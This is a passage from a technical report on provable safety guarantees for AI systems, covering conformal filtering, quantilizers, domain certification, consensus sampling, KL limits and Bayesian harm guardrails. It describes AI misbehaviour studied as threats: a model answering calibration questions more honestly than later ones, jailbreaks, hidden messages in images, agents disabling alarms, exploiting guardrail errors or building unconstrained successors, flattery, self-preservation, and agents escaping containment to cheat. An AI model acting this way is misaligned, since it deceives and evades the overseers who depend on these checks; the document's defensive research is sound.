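If only the mix of questions has changed, the developer can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new questions. Noh and colleagues tested this by putting mostly easy questions in the calibration set and mostly hard ones in the test set. At a 90 percent target, correctness in their medium-risk group dropped to 82 percent without reweighting. Reweighting raised it to 94 percent but cut the share of claims kept from 55 to 27 percent. At an 80 percent target, two of the three groups remained below the target even after reweighting. The weights are estimates, and if they are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds exactly. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proves a guarantee for changes in the mix of groups, but assumes that a classifier reliably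 estimates how likely each question is to belong to each group.

A system can also abstain on unfamiliar questions. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that translates instructions in everyday language into temporal logic, the language of the shields' rules. Before translating an instruction, it measures how far the instruction is from its nearest neighbours in a reference set, and passes unusual ones to a person. The developer can limit how often it passes on typical instructions. But no test based on finite data can detect every unfamiliar instruction, so the guarantee holds only if the system catches the important ones.

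A system can also adjust its threshold as it learns which answers were wrong. Kotte found that this reduced violations from 60 to 4 percent when the data changed gradually, but failed on the same sudden transfers. That failure is weak evidence against adaptive methods, because the rule printed in the paper lets more answers through after an error, when it should let fewer through. Kotte also tested a monitor that released answers only while the evidence supported the limit, and it correctly certified none of the 16 transfers. The monitor needed the right answer to every question, including those the system abstained on, which few real users could supply.

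### Questions chosen by an adversary

An adversary can break the guarantee without changing the model. If 10 percent of a system's filtered answers contain a false claim, someone who finds the questions that produce those answers can ask only those questions, and every answer will then contain a false claim. The guarantee fails because the questions are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. An attacker can also influence the answers in systems where several AI agents confer. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage fell from 90 to 74 percent when the other agents unanimously asserted a wrong answer.

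The AI itself could be the adversary by recognising calibration questions and answering them more honestly than later ones, which would make the threshold too loose for the later answers.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) reviews several methods that keep their coverage when an attacker can change an input by no more than a fixed amount. For an image, this amount can be a limit on the total change to its pixels. Such a limit is harder to apply to a question in English, because adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.

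Developers can also calibrate on deliberately corrupted inputs, which *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found makes predictions more robust. When Chen and colleagues replaced a quarter of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones, correctness fell far below the target. Putting the same proportion of false claims in the calibration answers restored correctness but left many more answers empty. With too few false claims in the calibration set, correctness stayed below the target, so the developer has to guess the strength of the attack in advance.

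### Mistakes in the labels

The guarantee limits the chance that an answer contains a claim the labellers would reject. If the labellers believe a common myth about a drug, the filter will treat the myth as true. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their own data because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from paid crowd workers. Later studies needed thousands of labels and mostly used language models to produce them. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare each medical claim with a reference answer, often written by another language model.

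Suppose labellers would accept every claim in at least 90 percent of filtered answers, but 5 percent of all filtered answers contain a false claim that they would miss. Then at least 85 percent of the answers are wholly correct, by the union bound. This calculation requires an estimate of the labellers' error rate, so more careful experts must check a random sample.

Random labelling mistakes can also make a filter too strict. If a labeller wrongly rejects a true claim with a very high score, the cutoff for that answer rises sharply, and enough such mistakes will raise the threshold used for all answers. Stricter limits also make a system abstain more often, as *IntroConformal* (2026) found in tests on AI models that interpret images.

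Statisticians can correct for random labeling errors if they know the error rate, as *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) explains. Systematic errors are harder to fix because nothing in the labels reveals them. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes AI judges that withhold uncertain verdicts and have a guaranteed error rate on the rest. This could make large calibration sets much cheaper, but the judges need calibration too, so someone still has to supply a smaller set of correct labels. The Scientist AI is meant to avoid treating labels as facts by separating what people claim from what is true.

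## Limiting outputs by comparison with a trusted source

A hospital can estimate its AI's error rate from labelled answers, but some harms are too rare to appear in any sample, and others are too well hidden for a labeller to notice. A developer can still limit these harms by comparing the AI with a source that people already trust, such as an experienced pharmacist or an older model. The source's possible outputs and their probabilities form a reference distribution. The guarantee is that the AI is at most a given number of times as likely as the source to do harm. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to define harm, but it is only useful if the source is safe.

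### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor presented the quantilizer in 2016. It uses a reference distribution over actions and a utility function that scores each action by how well it seems to serve the goal. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action is dangerous if the utility function leaves something out. MIRI gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it will cause a crash. A quantilizer instead ranks the reference actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to their reference probabilities.

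Suppose q is 1 percent. The actions it keeps have a total reference probability of 0.01, so scaling them up to a total of 1 multiplies each probability by 100. All other actions get a probability of zero. For every action a, therefore,

P(a) ≤ P_ref(a) / q

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, on any scale that starts at zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

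expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the reference

If the reference source causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes at most one in 10,000. The bound holds for every cost function c, so the developer doesn't need to know c. Taylor also showed that no other agent that satisfies the bound for every c has a higher expected utility.

A simple approximation is to draw 100 actions from the reference source and take the one with the highest score. This can do harm only if at least one of the 100 is harmful, so by the union bound the risk is again at most 100 times the source's. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but an agent that selects as hard as it can might end up choosing only among bad ones. (*Embedded Agency* (2019) also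 asks where a trusted distribution would come from.)

The bound is useful only if the reference risk is far below q. If experienced traders have a 2 percent chance of causing a serious loss, a factor of 100 gives a limit of 200 percent. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. People may accept such actions because the benefits balance the risks, but a quantilizer with a faulty utility function could keep the risks and lose the benefits.

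### Choosing one step at a time

Most tasks take more than one decision. Suppose an agent types a ten-digit code, and only one of the ten billion possible codes opens a dam. A reference source that types digits at random has a one in ten billion chance of opening it. A quantilizer with q = 10% picks each digit from the best tenth of the options, which is a single digit. If the utility function ranks the right digit first every time, the agent will certainly open the dam.

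Each step can multiply the probability by 1/q, so over ten steps the factor is

(1/0.1)¹⁰ = 10¹⁰

With a reference risk of one in a million, the "limit" on the risk would be 10,000, which rules out nothing.

The agent could instead rank complete ten-step plans and pick from the best 10 percent of those. The expected harm of the whole plan is then at most ten times the reference's, but the agent has to evaluate everything in advance, including its response to any surprise. Choosing step by step keeps the same limit on total expected harm if each step's harm depends only on that step. But the factors of 10 for each step multiply if the harm comes from a particular combination of ordinary steps, as it easily could.

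### Keeping a chatbot on its subject

A health service might want a chatbot that answers only medical questions. Users can often defeat a chatbot's training by adding a string of odd characters to a forbidden request. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) limit the probability of each off-topic response for every possible prompt, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

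Their system, VALID, uses two models. A large model writes a response to the prompt. A small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subject, then assigns the response a probability without seeing the prompt. VALID releases the response only if

L(response | prompt) / G(response) ≤ 2^(k × N)

where L and G are the probabilities from the large model and the guide, N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the response, and the developer chooses k. After T failed attempts, VALID abstains.

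One attempt can release a given response with probability at most 2^(k × N) × G(response). By the union bound,

P(response | any prompt) ≤ T × 2^(k × N) × G(response)

Nothing on the right depends on the prompt, so an attacker cannot raise the limit by rewording a request.

Suppose k = 2, T = 1 and a response has ten tokens. If the response is off-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, the limit is 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. If the response is medical and the guide gives each token 0.05, the limit is about 10⁻⁷, ten million times higher.

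Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computing news, and medical questions. The medical guide had 184 million parameters, about 2 percent as many as the large model. When they set k so that VALID wrongly rejected 10 percent of permitted texts, the limit was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95 percent of the off-topic texts in all three tests.

Stricter limits also block more good answers. On PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, the large model scored 73.4 percent on its own. When a correct answer counted only if VALID would also accept it, the score fell to 66.7 percent with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7 percent with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

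These limits apply to each response separately, which makes them much weaker than they look. If there are a trillion ways to phrase advice on tax fraud, and each can have a probability of up to 10⁻¹⁰, the union bound on the probability of giving such advice is 100. Since no probability can exceed 1, this bound rules out nothing. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the limits for all forbidden responses, and instead report the highest limit in a finite set of test responses.

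The guide also checks only whether a response resembles text on its subject. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about how often to file a tax report, so a tax chatbot might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower. A small guide may be unable to tell a sentence from its opposite, so a medical chatbot could recommend a fatal dose as easily as the correct one.

### Agreement between several models

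*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) shows how a developer who has several models and doesn't know which to trust can combine them so that the result is nearly as safe as the safest ones. The paper mainly addresses harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture. The model that hid the message gives that exact picture a much higher probability than other models do, so comparing the probabilities reveals the message.

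The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe. In each round, the system picks a model at random, draws a response from it, and asks all k models for the probability of that response. It releases the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k. With three models and s = 2, two responses might compare as follows:

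| Response | Model A | Model B | Model C | Two lowest, average | All three, average | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3% | 0.25% | 0.2% | 0.225% | 0.25% | 90% |
| With hidden message | 0.001% | 0.002% | 9% | 0.0015% | 3.001% | 0.05% |

If the system releases nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

The proof is short. The chance of drawing a given response in one round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of release cancels the average and leaves the average of the s lowest probabilities, which cannot exceed the average over any s models, including the safe ones. Adding up over all harmful responses and R rounds gives

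P(harm) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

If the two safest models each do harm once in a million responses and R is 10, the combined risk is at most one in 100,000, even if an attacker controls the third model. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a malicious model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response, which is 2 bits when R is 3. Leaks and other risks can accumulate over repeated requests.

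One test of consensus sampling used an image model. Two of the three sources produced ordinary pictures, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none in 30 trials at any setting, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent with one round to zero with four.

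This was an easy test, as Kalai and colleagues say. The two honest sources were the same model, so they agreed as much as possible, and the dishonest source gave its own picture a probability of 1. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12 percent, though the proof is stronger evidence than the trials.

### Too little agreement, or too much

The system abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the chance that it releases a response in a single round and R is the number of rounds. Z depends on the models' overlap, which is how much probability they place on the same responses. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 20 percent, Z is at least 10 percent, and the system abstains at most 35 percent of the time with ten rounds. More rounds reduce abstention but raise the limit on harm in proportion to R.

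Overlap is high for yes-or-no questions but can be tiny for long texts, even between harmless models. Small differences in style, such as punctuation, may add up over several pages until almost no text is likely under both models. Kalai and colleagues suggest training models to stay close to a common standard, or having large models give hints to a small, trusted one that writes the answer.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) avoids abstention by returning one of the rejected responses when every round fails. This adds a second term to the limit:

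P(harm) ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × (risk of the fallback)

The paper argues that the second term becomes negligible as R grows. But if Z is 0.1 percent, as it could easily be for a long text, there is about a 90 percent chance that all of 100 rounds fail. Most responses would then come from the fallback, and we could infer little about them from the guarantee.

Consensus sampling also fails if the models share a flaw. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safety training, makes two of the three models comply half the time. With s = 2, the average risk of the two safest models is then about 25 percent, and with four rounds the limit reaches 100 percent. Setting s = 1 would compare the system with only the safest model, but one malicious model could then make the system abstain on everything. Some jailbreaks work on many models, so Kalai and colleagues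 expect their method to be more useful against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models separately.

Developers can make shared flaws less likely by training the models in different ways, but this also tends to reduce the overlap between the models. To preserve useful overlap, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, train one copy of a model on each supplier's data. They combine the copies token by token, giving each token the lowest probability that any copy assigns to it and rescaling the results to sum to one, and then train a new model on the combined output. In their experiments, this suppressed habits that came from one supplier's data, including bad medical advice, and kept skills learned from every supplier's data.

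The combined model never abstains, but the rescaling weakens any guarantee about whole responses. If the lowest probabilities sum to 0.9 at each token, rescaling multiplies the limit by 1/0.9 per token, which compounds to a factor of about 38,000 over 100 tokens. The limit for a quantilizer that chooses step by step compounds in the same way.

### Staying close to a learned imitator

AI companies often use a looser limit when they train language models by reinforcement learning. They reward good responses but penalise the model for moving away from a base model that has learned to predict human text. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

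KL(new ‖ base) = average of ln(P_new / P_base) over the new model's outputs

The divergence is measured in nats. Because it uses logarithms, limits on separate steps add up instead of multiplying. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which aims to reduce copyright risk, gives each token a divergence budget and proves that the whole text's divergence from a safe model stays within the sum of those budgets.

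A limit on the average is much weaker than a cap on every output. If the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a limit of 1 nat on the average still allows a chance of about 9.5 percent, while a cap of e (about 2.7) on every ratio would allow less than three in a million.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a deeper problem, which is that the base model only imitates the people developers trust. Suppose a pharmacist would never falsify a record. Limited data cannot establish this, so an imitator trained on it might give falsification a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copied the imitator exactly would have zero divergence from it but would sometimes falsify records.

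The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns a prior probability to every computer program that might describe the pharmacist, with shorter programs getting higher priors. One program could be "follow the manual", and another "follow the manual until the first power cut, then do whatever earns the most reward". If there has never been a power cut, the two programs fit the data equally well. If the second is 20 bits longer, its probability stays at about a millionth of the first's, however long the pharmacist has worked without a power cut.

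When the power fails, an agent can switch to the reward-seeking strategy using about 20 bits, or 14 nats, of the limit, then continue for years without using any more. Cohen and colleagues prove that after any new kind of event, some strategy earns nearly the maximum reward and stays close to the imitator. How close it stays depends mainly on how briefly a program can describe the reward and the event, not on how safely the pharmacist behaves. If the reward is flawed, so that only dangerous strategies come near the maximum, the limit may not prevent them.

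More data helps very little, because there is nearly always some simple event that has not happened yet. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because even enormous datasets lack some road conditions.

No computer can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It learned to stay silent, because the student then often stayed silent too, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. It could do this reliably with 20 nats and with moderate success with 10.

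Most of the divergence from the original model came in the first few replies, since silence was easy to predict once it had become a pattern. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations above the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000 in probability, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly ignore a student in this way. The experiment shows that an agent allowed only a small divergence can make a lasting change in behaviour, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to the reward.

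Their remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory of the person assigns to it. Suppose one theory assigns 70 percent to "fill the prescription" and 30 percent to "call the doctor", while another assigns 50 percent to filling it, 40 percent to calling, and 10 percent to "do nothing". The lowest figures for the three actions are 50, 30 and 0 percent. These sum to 80 percent, so the imitator asks a person for help the other 20 percent of the time.

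If the correct theory is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore at least as close to the person. The imitator gives zero probability to an action the person would never take, so the agent cannot take it either. The imitator also asks for help less often over time. But the exact method takes too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test. They think a group of separately trained models might be a substitute, but they would not rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible without strong reasons to think it covered every relevant theory.

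### How far to depart from the source

A good record does not prove that a source will be safe in its new role. An AI may make many more decisions than a pharmacist, so rare mistakes matter more. A person's actions may also be safe only because of what the person does next. Someone who switches off an alarm to repair it will normally switch it on again, but an agent that copies only the first step may not.

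A tighter limit keeps the system closer to the source in both safety and ability. A quantilizer with q = 1% can match the best of a hundred typical plans from a pharmacist, but it will almost never find a treatment that a pharmacist would think of once in a billion attempts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects weaker optimisation as a safeguard on the grounds that it would probably reduce performance a lot, since it restricts good plans as well as bad ones. This objection is strong for a general assistant sold commercially, but weaker for a system that makes a few high-stakes decisions, where ordinary human competence may be enough.

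In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data to decide how far a system may depart from its source. They start with a safe policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a new policy trained to perform better, and cap the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the safe one's. To estimate the risk at each cap, they reweight the safe policy's past actions. For example, an action the new policy would take three times as often counts three times. Starting from the safest setting, they raise the cap as long as the estimated risk, with a margin for error, stays within the user's limit.

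In tests on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit sometimes gave better results than a loose one, because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that could not work. The guarantee assumes that the world responds to each action as it did before. It also covers only harms that someone can recognise and record, and a strict limit requires a long record. A disaster that has never happened has no recorded cases to reweight, so estimating its probability requires a theory of what could cause it.

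## Bounding the chance of harm with a Bayesian estimate

Usually several theories of what could cause a disaster fit the data, and they may disagree about how likely the disaster is. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each action, using plausible theories that are pessimistic about that action, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

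The guardrail runs each time the agent proposes an action, so it only has to judge one action in one situation. This is a much smaller task than testing every possible input in advance, which nobody can do. Developers need data that contain information about harm, but they do not have to write a formal definition of it.

### Three theories about one prescription

Suppose a hospital's AI agent proposes giving a patient two drugs together, and three theories fit the hospital's records:

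| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: the drugs do not interact | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| B: together they strain the kidneys | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| C: together they can stop the heart in patients with a certain gene | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The average, weighted by the posterior, is

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0332

or about 3.3 percent. The worst of the two leading theories gives 1 percent, and the worst of all three gives 60 percent. With a limit of 5 percent, a guardrail that uses the average allows the prescription, and one that uses the worst of all three blocks it. With a limit of 2 percent, the average also blocks it, but the worst of the two leading theories does not. Taking the worst case is therefore more cautious than averaging only if the set of theories is large enough.

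A guardrail that ignores theory C allows a prescription that has a 60 percent chance of serious harm if C is true. A guardrail that includes C denies the patient a useful treatment, and if theory A is true, which is much more likely, it does so to avoid a risk of one in a thousand. Including theories with such small weights would probably block most other treatments too, because almost any action looks disastrous under at least one of them. Blocking can also prolong the doubt, because the hospital may never get the data to rule out theory C if no patient ever takes both drugs.

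### The result for independent data

Bengio and colleagues first assume that the observations are independent draws from a source that never changes. They write D for the data so far, τ for a theory, τ* for the true theory, x for the proposed action and its circumstances, and H = 1 for the event that harm occurs. The guardrail picks the theory τ̃ with the highest value of

P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

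which is the theory's posterior weight multiplied by its estimate of harm. For the three theories about the drugs, the products are 0.0007, 0.0025 and 0.03, so the guardrail picks theory C and estimates the risk at 60 percent. If new data reduced C's weight below about 0.4 percent, B would have the highest product and the estimate would fall to 1 percent.

The theorem states that, with probability 1, there is some number of observations N after which

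P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D)

The proof relies on independent data eventually giving the true theory the largest posterior weight. After that, any other theory has a lower weight, so its product can exceed the true theory's only if it predicts more harm.

The theorem does not specify how large N is, so the hospital cannot tell whether it has enough data. An agent's data are also rarely independent. For example, if the agent stops prescribing a drug after one bad reaction, that decision changes its later data.

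### The result for dependent data

When the data are dependent, the true theory might never get the largest weight, but it is unlikely to lose most of the weight it started with. For any δ between 0 and 1, the chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior probability is at most δ.

The two theories from the start of this report show why. Suppose theory B is true. It had a prior of 0.1, whose reciprocal is 10, and gave the drug a 50 percent chance of causing a bad reaction. If the first patient reacts, B's posterior rises to 0.36 and its reciprocal falls to 2.8. If the patient doesn't react, the posterior falls to 0.058 and the reciprocal rises to 17.2. The two outcomes are equally likely under B, so the average reciprocal is still 10.

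The same calculation shows that, for any set of theories and any kind of data, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises on average. This limits the chance of a large rise, as it does for the wealth of the gambler who plays only fair games. By Ville's inequality, if B is the true theory, the chance that its posterior ever falls to a tenth of its prior is at most 10 percent.

The guardrail uses it to decide which theories to consider. It ranks them by posterior weight and includes the nth theory if

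P(theory n | D) ≥ α × (total posterior weight of theories 1 to n)

where the developer picks α between 0 and 1. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ the highest P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) among the included theories

This holds because the true theory's posterior probably always stays above α, and the set always includes any theory with a weight of at least α. The one probability δ covers every action the agent ever proposes, so the operator doesn't have to add up a separate chance of error for each action.

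For the two drugs, the ratios of each theory's weight to the running total are 1, 0.26 and 0.05. An α of 0.05 or less includes all three theories, and an α between 0.05 and 0.26 leaves out only theory C. Even if the true theory had a prior of 0.5, an α above 0.05 would require a δ above 10 percent, so the hospital could not leave out theory C and still claim 90 percent confidence in the bound.

The problem is much worse with a long list of theories. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million, 99 percent confidence requires an α below one in a hundred million. Even a theory with that little posterior weight could then block an action.

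Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, which divides the highest product of weight and harm by δ × P(τ*). For the two drugs, a δ of 5 percent and a prior of 0.2 give a bound of 0.03/(0.05 × 0.2) = 3, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Exploding levers

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simple game in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of ten levers. Each lever has a known, random string of ten zeros and ones, and the game has a hidden string of the same length. A lever's average reward is the number of positions where its string and the hidden string both have a one, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden strings as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every pull.

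If a payment exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends. The levers that pay best are therefore the most dangerous, as a company's most profitable decisions might be. Each game lasted at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked a lever and the agent often died. With α near 0, it blocked almost every lever, so the agent seldom died but earned little. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that used the posterior average, though in some settings the agent died more often and earned less. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the guardrail with a low α, although the data in the game were not independent.

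A guarantee with 95 percent confidence would need an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At settings that low, the guardrail blocks almost everything. At higher settings, it underestimated the risk less often than the theorem allows, but mainly because it overestimated the risk of fairly safe levers. For levers with a 50 percent chance of exploding, it usually underestimated the risk when α was high.

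The limit on each action also matters. With a limit of 10 percent per pull, even a guardrail with access to the hidden string let the agent die often. Twenty-five pulls that each carry a 10 percent risk have a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

### Predicting harm from language-model agents

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method on a larger scale. Its guardrails use a language model to predict the consequences of an action and block the action if the predicted consequences are bad. The test shows how well current models predict harm, but it does not measure the Bayesian bound, because the guardrails use a single prediction instead of a posterior over theories.

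They tested four models as agents on digital office work and simulated household tasks. Each cell in this table gives the score without a guardrail and then with one that could block actions:

| Model | Office work: following safety rules | Office work: completing tasks | Household: tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
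| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail made all four agents follow the rules better in office work, but only one of them completed more household tasks safely. The guardrail also used about six times as many tokens in office work and three times as many in the household.

The predictions were less accurate further into the future. A predictor could also have high overall accuracy while missing many dangerous actions, because most actions were safe. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content.

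### Agents that plan for the worst plausible world

A guardrail blocks bad proposals from an agent that may not account for safety. An earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), builds caution into the agent itself. The agent ranks its theories of the world by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until their total weight exceeds a fraction β. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of the kept theories gives it, then chooses the plan with the highest score. With the three theories about the drugs, a β of 0.9 would keep A and B, and a β of 0.99 would keep all three.

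Such an agent would avoid anything new, so it also has a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program. At each step the agent samples a theory of the world and a theory of the mentor from its posterior. If, under these theories, the mentor would do better than the agent's worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also lets the mentor act when that estimate is zero.

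Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the chance of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. For an event E,

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the prior of a particular theory, which matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can favour the truth over this theory. By the argument about reciprocals, its weight will therefore probably stay high enough for an agent with a large β to keep considering it. Causing E would then have a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

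In the pharmacist example, theories that fit the data until the first power cut made an imitator unsafe, but here similar theories make the agent cautious. The designers don't have to know what E is, which is a major advantage because nobody can list every possible catastrophe in advance. The mentor doesn't have to recognise a catastrophe either, but must avoid causing one.

However, the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. If w is one in a million, 99 percent confidence requires a β of 0.99999999. The agent also avoids unprecedented good events, such as a new cure. The results on reward and requests for help apply only to the long run and set no limit on how long the agent takes to learn. For any rich set of theories, the calculations are far too large to carry out.

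*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's result because they assume a positive prior for the true world and set no deadline for learning. Plaut and colleagues also describe an exception, in which the mentor's behaviour comes from a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent can then avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this model, in which the overall chance of safety is the product of the chances at each step.

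A newer design is simpler and has stronger proofs. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the agent's real rewards are between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever it expects an average future reward of −1 or less. If L is 1,000, a 0.2 percent chance of receiving −1,000 from then on is enough to trigger the handover.

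Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as the best of several mentors. In the first T steps, the number of steps at which it does noticeably worse grows only about as fast as T^(2/3). Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises a given event. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the agent's own planning will never cause that event before a mentor does. A complicated catastrophe takes a longer program to recognise. Ten more bits require an L about a thousand times larger, which makes the agent defer at slighter doubts.

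This agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and it avoids harmless novelty as well as danger. It might build a successor without the same constraints, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

### When the true theory is missing

All of these proofs assume that the true theory is among those the system considers. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong when it isn't, using the example of a fair coin and a system that considers only two theories, such as 70 percent heads and 30 percent heads. The system's posterior swings between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other infinitely many times.

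With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can be close overall and still be badly wrong about a rare danger, because rare events have little effect on how well it fits the data.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the bound, argues that checking this assumption means checking that the system's world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. This is a strong objection, although the bound does not require a perfect theory. For any given action, it holds as long as one of the included theories predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does. It is hard to know, however, that the included theories meet this condition for every action that matters.

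Developers could instead include every theory that a computer program can express, which Cohen and Hutter suggest as one option. It is then easy to accept the assumption that the true theory is among them. But the true theory's prior may be tiny, so α must be even smaller, and the guardrail may block nearly everything.

### What counts as harm

The proofs also treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and that has a probability under every theory. People can define harm in ordinary language. In the 2026 plan for the Scientist AI, for example, Bengio and colleagues let the posterior cover several interpretations of such a definition.

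Records of harm create another problem. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data won't show which is right. If an agent disables an alarm, the second theory predicts no harm because nobody will record any. A guardrail with a small enough α will probably keep both theories, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harmful.

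### Six open problems

Bengio and colleagues list what researchers would have to solve before anyone could use the guardrail in practice:

- **Too much caution:** how to limit the amount by which the guardrail overestimates harm. A mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.
- **Computing the posterior:** how to estimate it efficiently. They suggest training a neural network to do most of the work in advance.
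- **Finding the cautious theory:** how to search for it quickly enough while the agent waits.
- **Incomplete theories:** how to get a bound without a full theory of the world, which would be too large to use. People often manage with short stories about what could go wrong.
- **Harm in ordinary language:** how to turn a written rule into an event with a probability, since labelling enough examples by hand is impractical.
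- **Errors in the estimates:** how to allow for a neural network's mistakes, especially if the agent learns to exploit them.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is optimistic about the second problem because estimates of the posterior can approach the correct values as computing power grows, even without more data. More computing power could therefore make the guardrail safer. But it would also make the agent better at searching for actions whose harm the network underestimates, so the last problem may become harder. LawZero, the organisation developing the Scientist AI, expects it to provide guardrails for other AI agents.

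## How the Scientist AI is meant to work

A guardrail needs honest estimates of harm, and Bengio doubts that AI models trained in the usual way can supply them. These models first learn to predict the next word in text that people wrote. People write to persuade, sell and protect themselves as well as to inform, so a model that imitates their writing can pick up the same aims. Developers then reward the answers that human raters prefer, so a model can earn reward by flattering the raters. Bengio and colleagues use the term implicit agency for goal-directed behaviour, such as flattery or self-preservation, that the designers never specified. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection.

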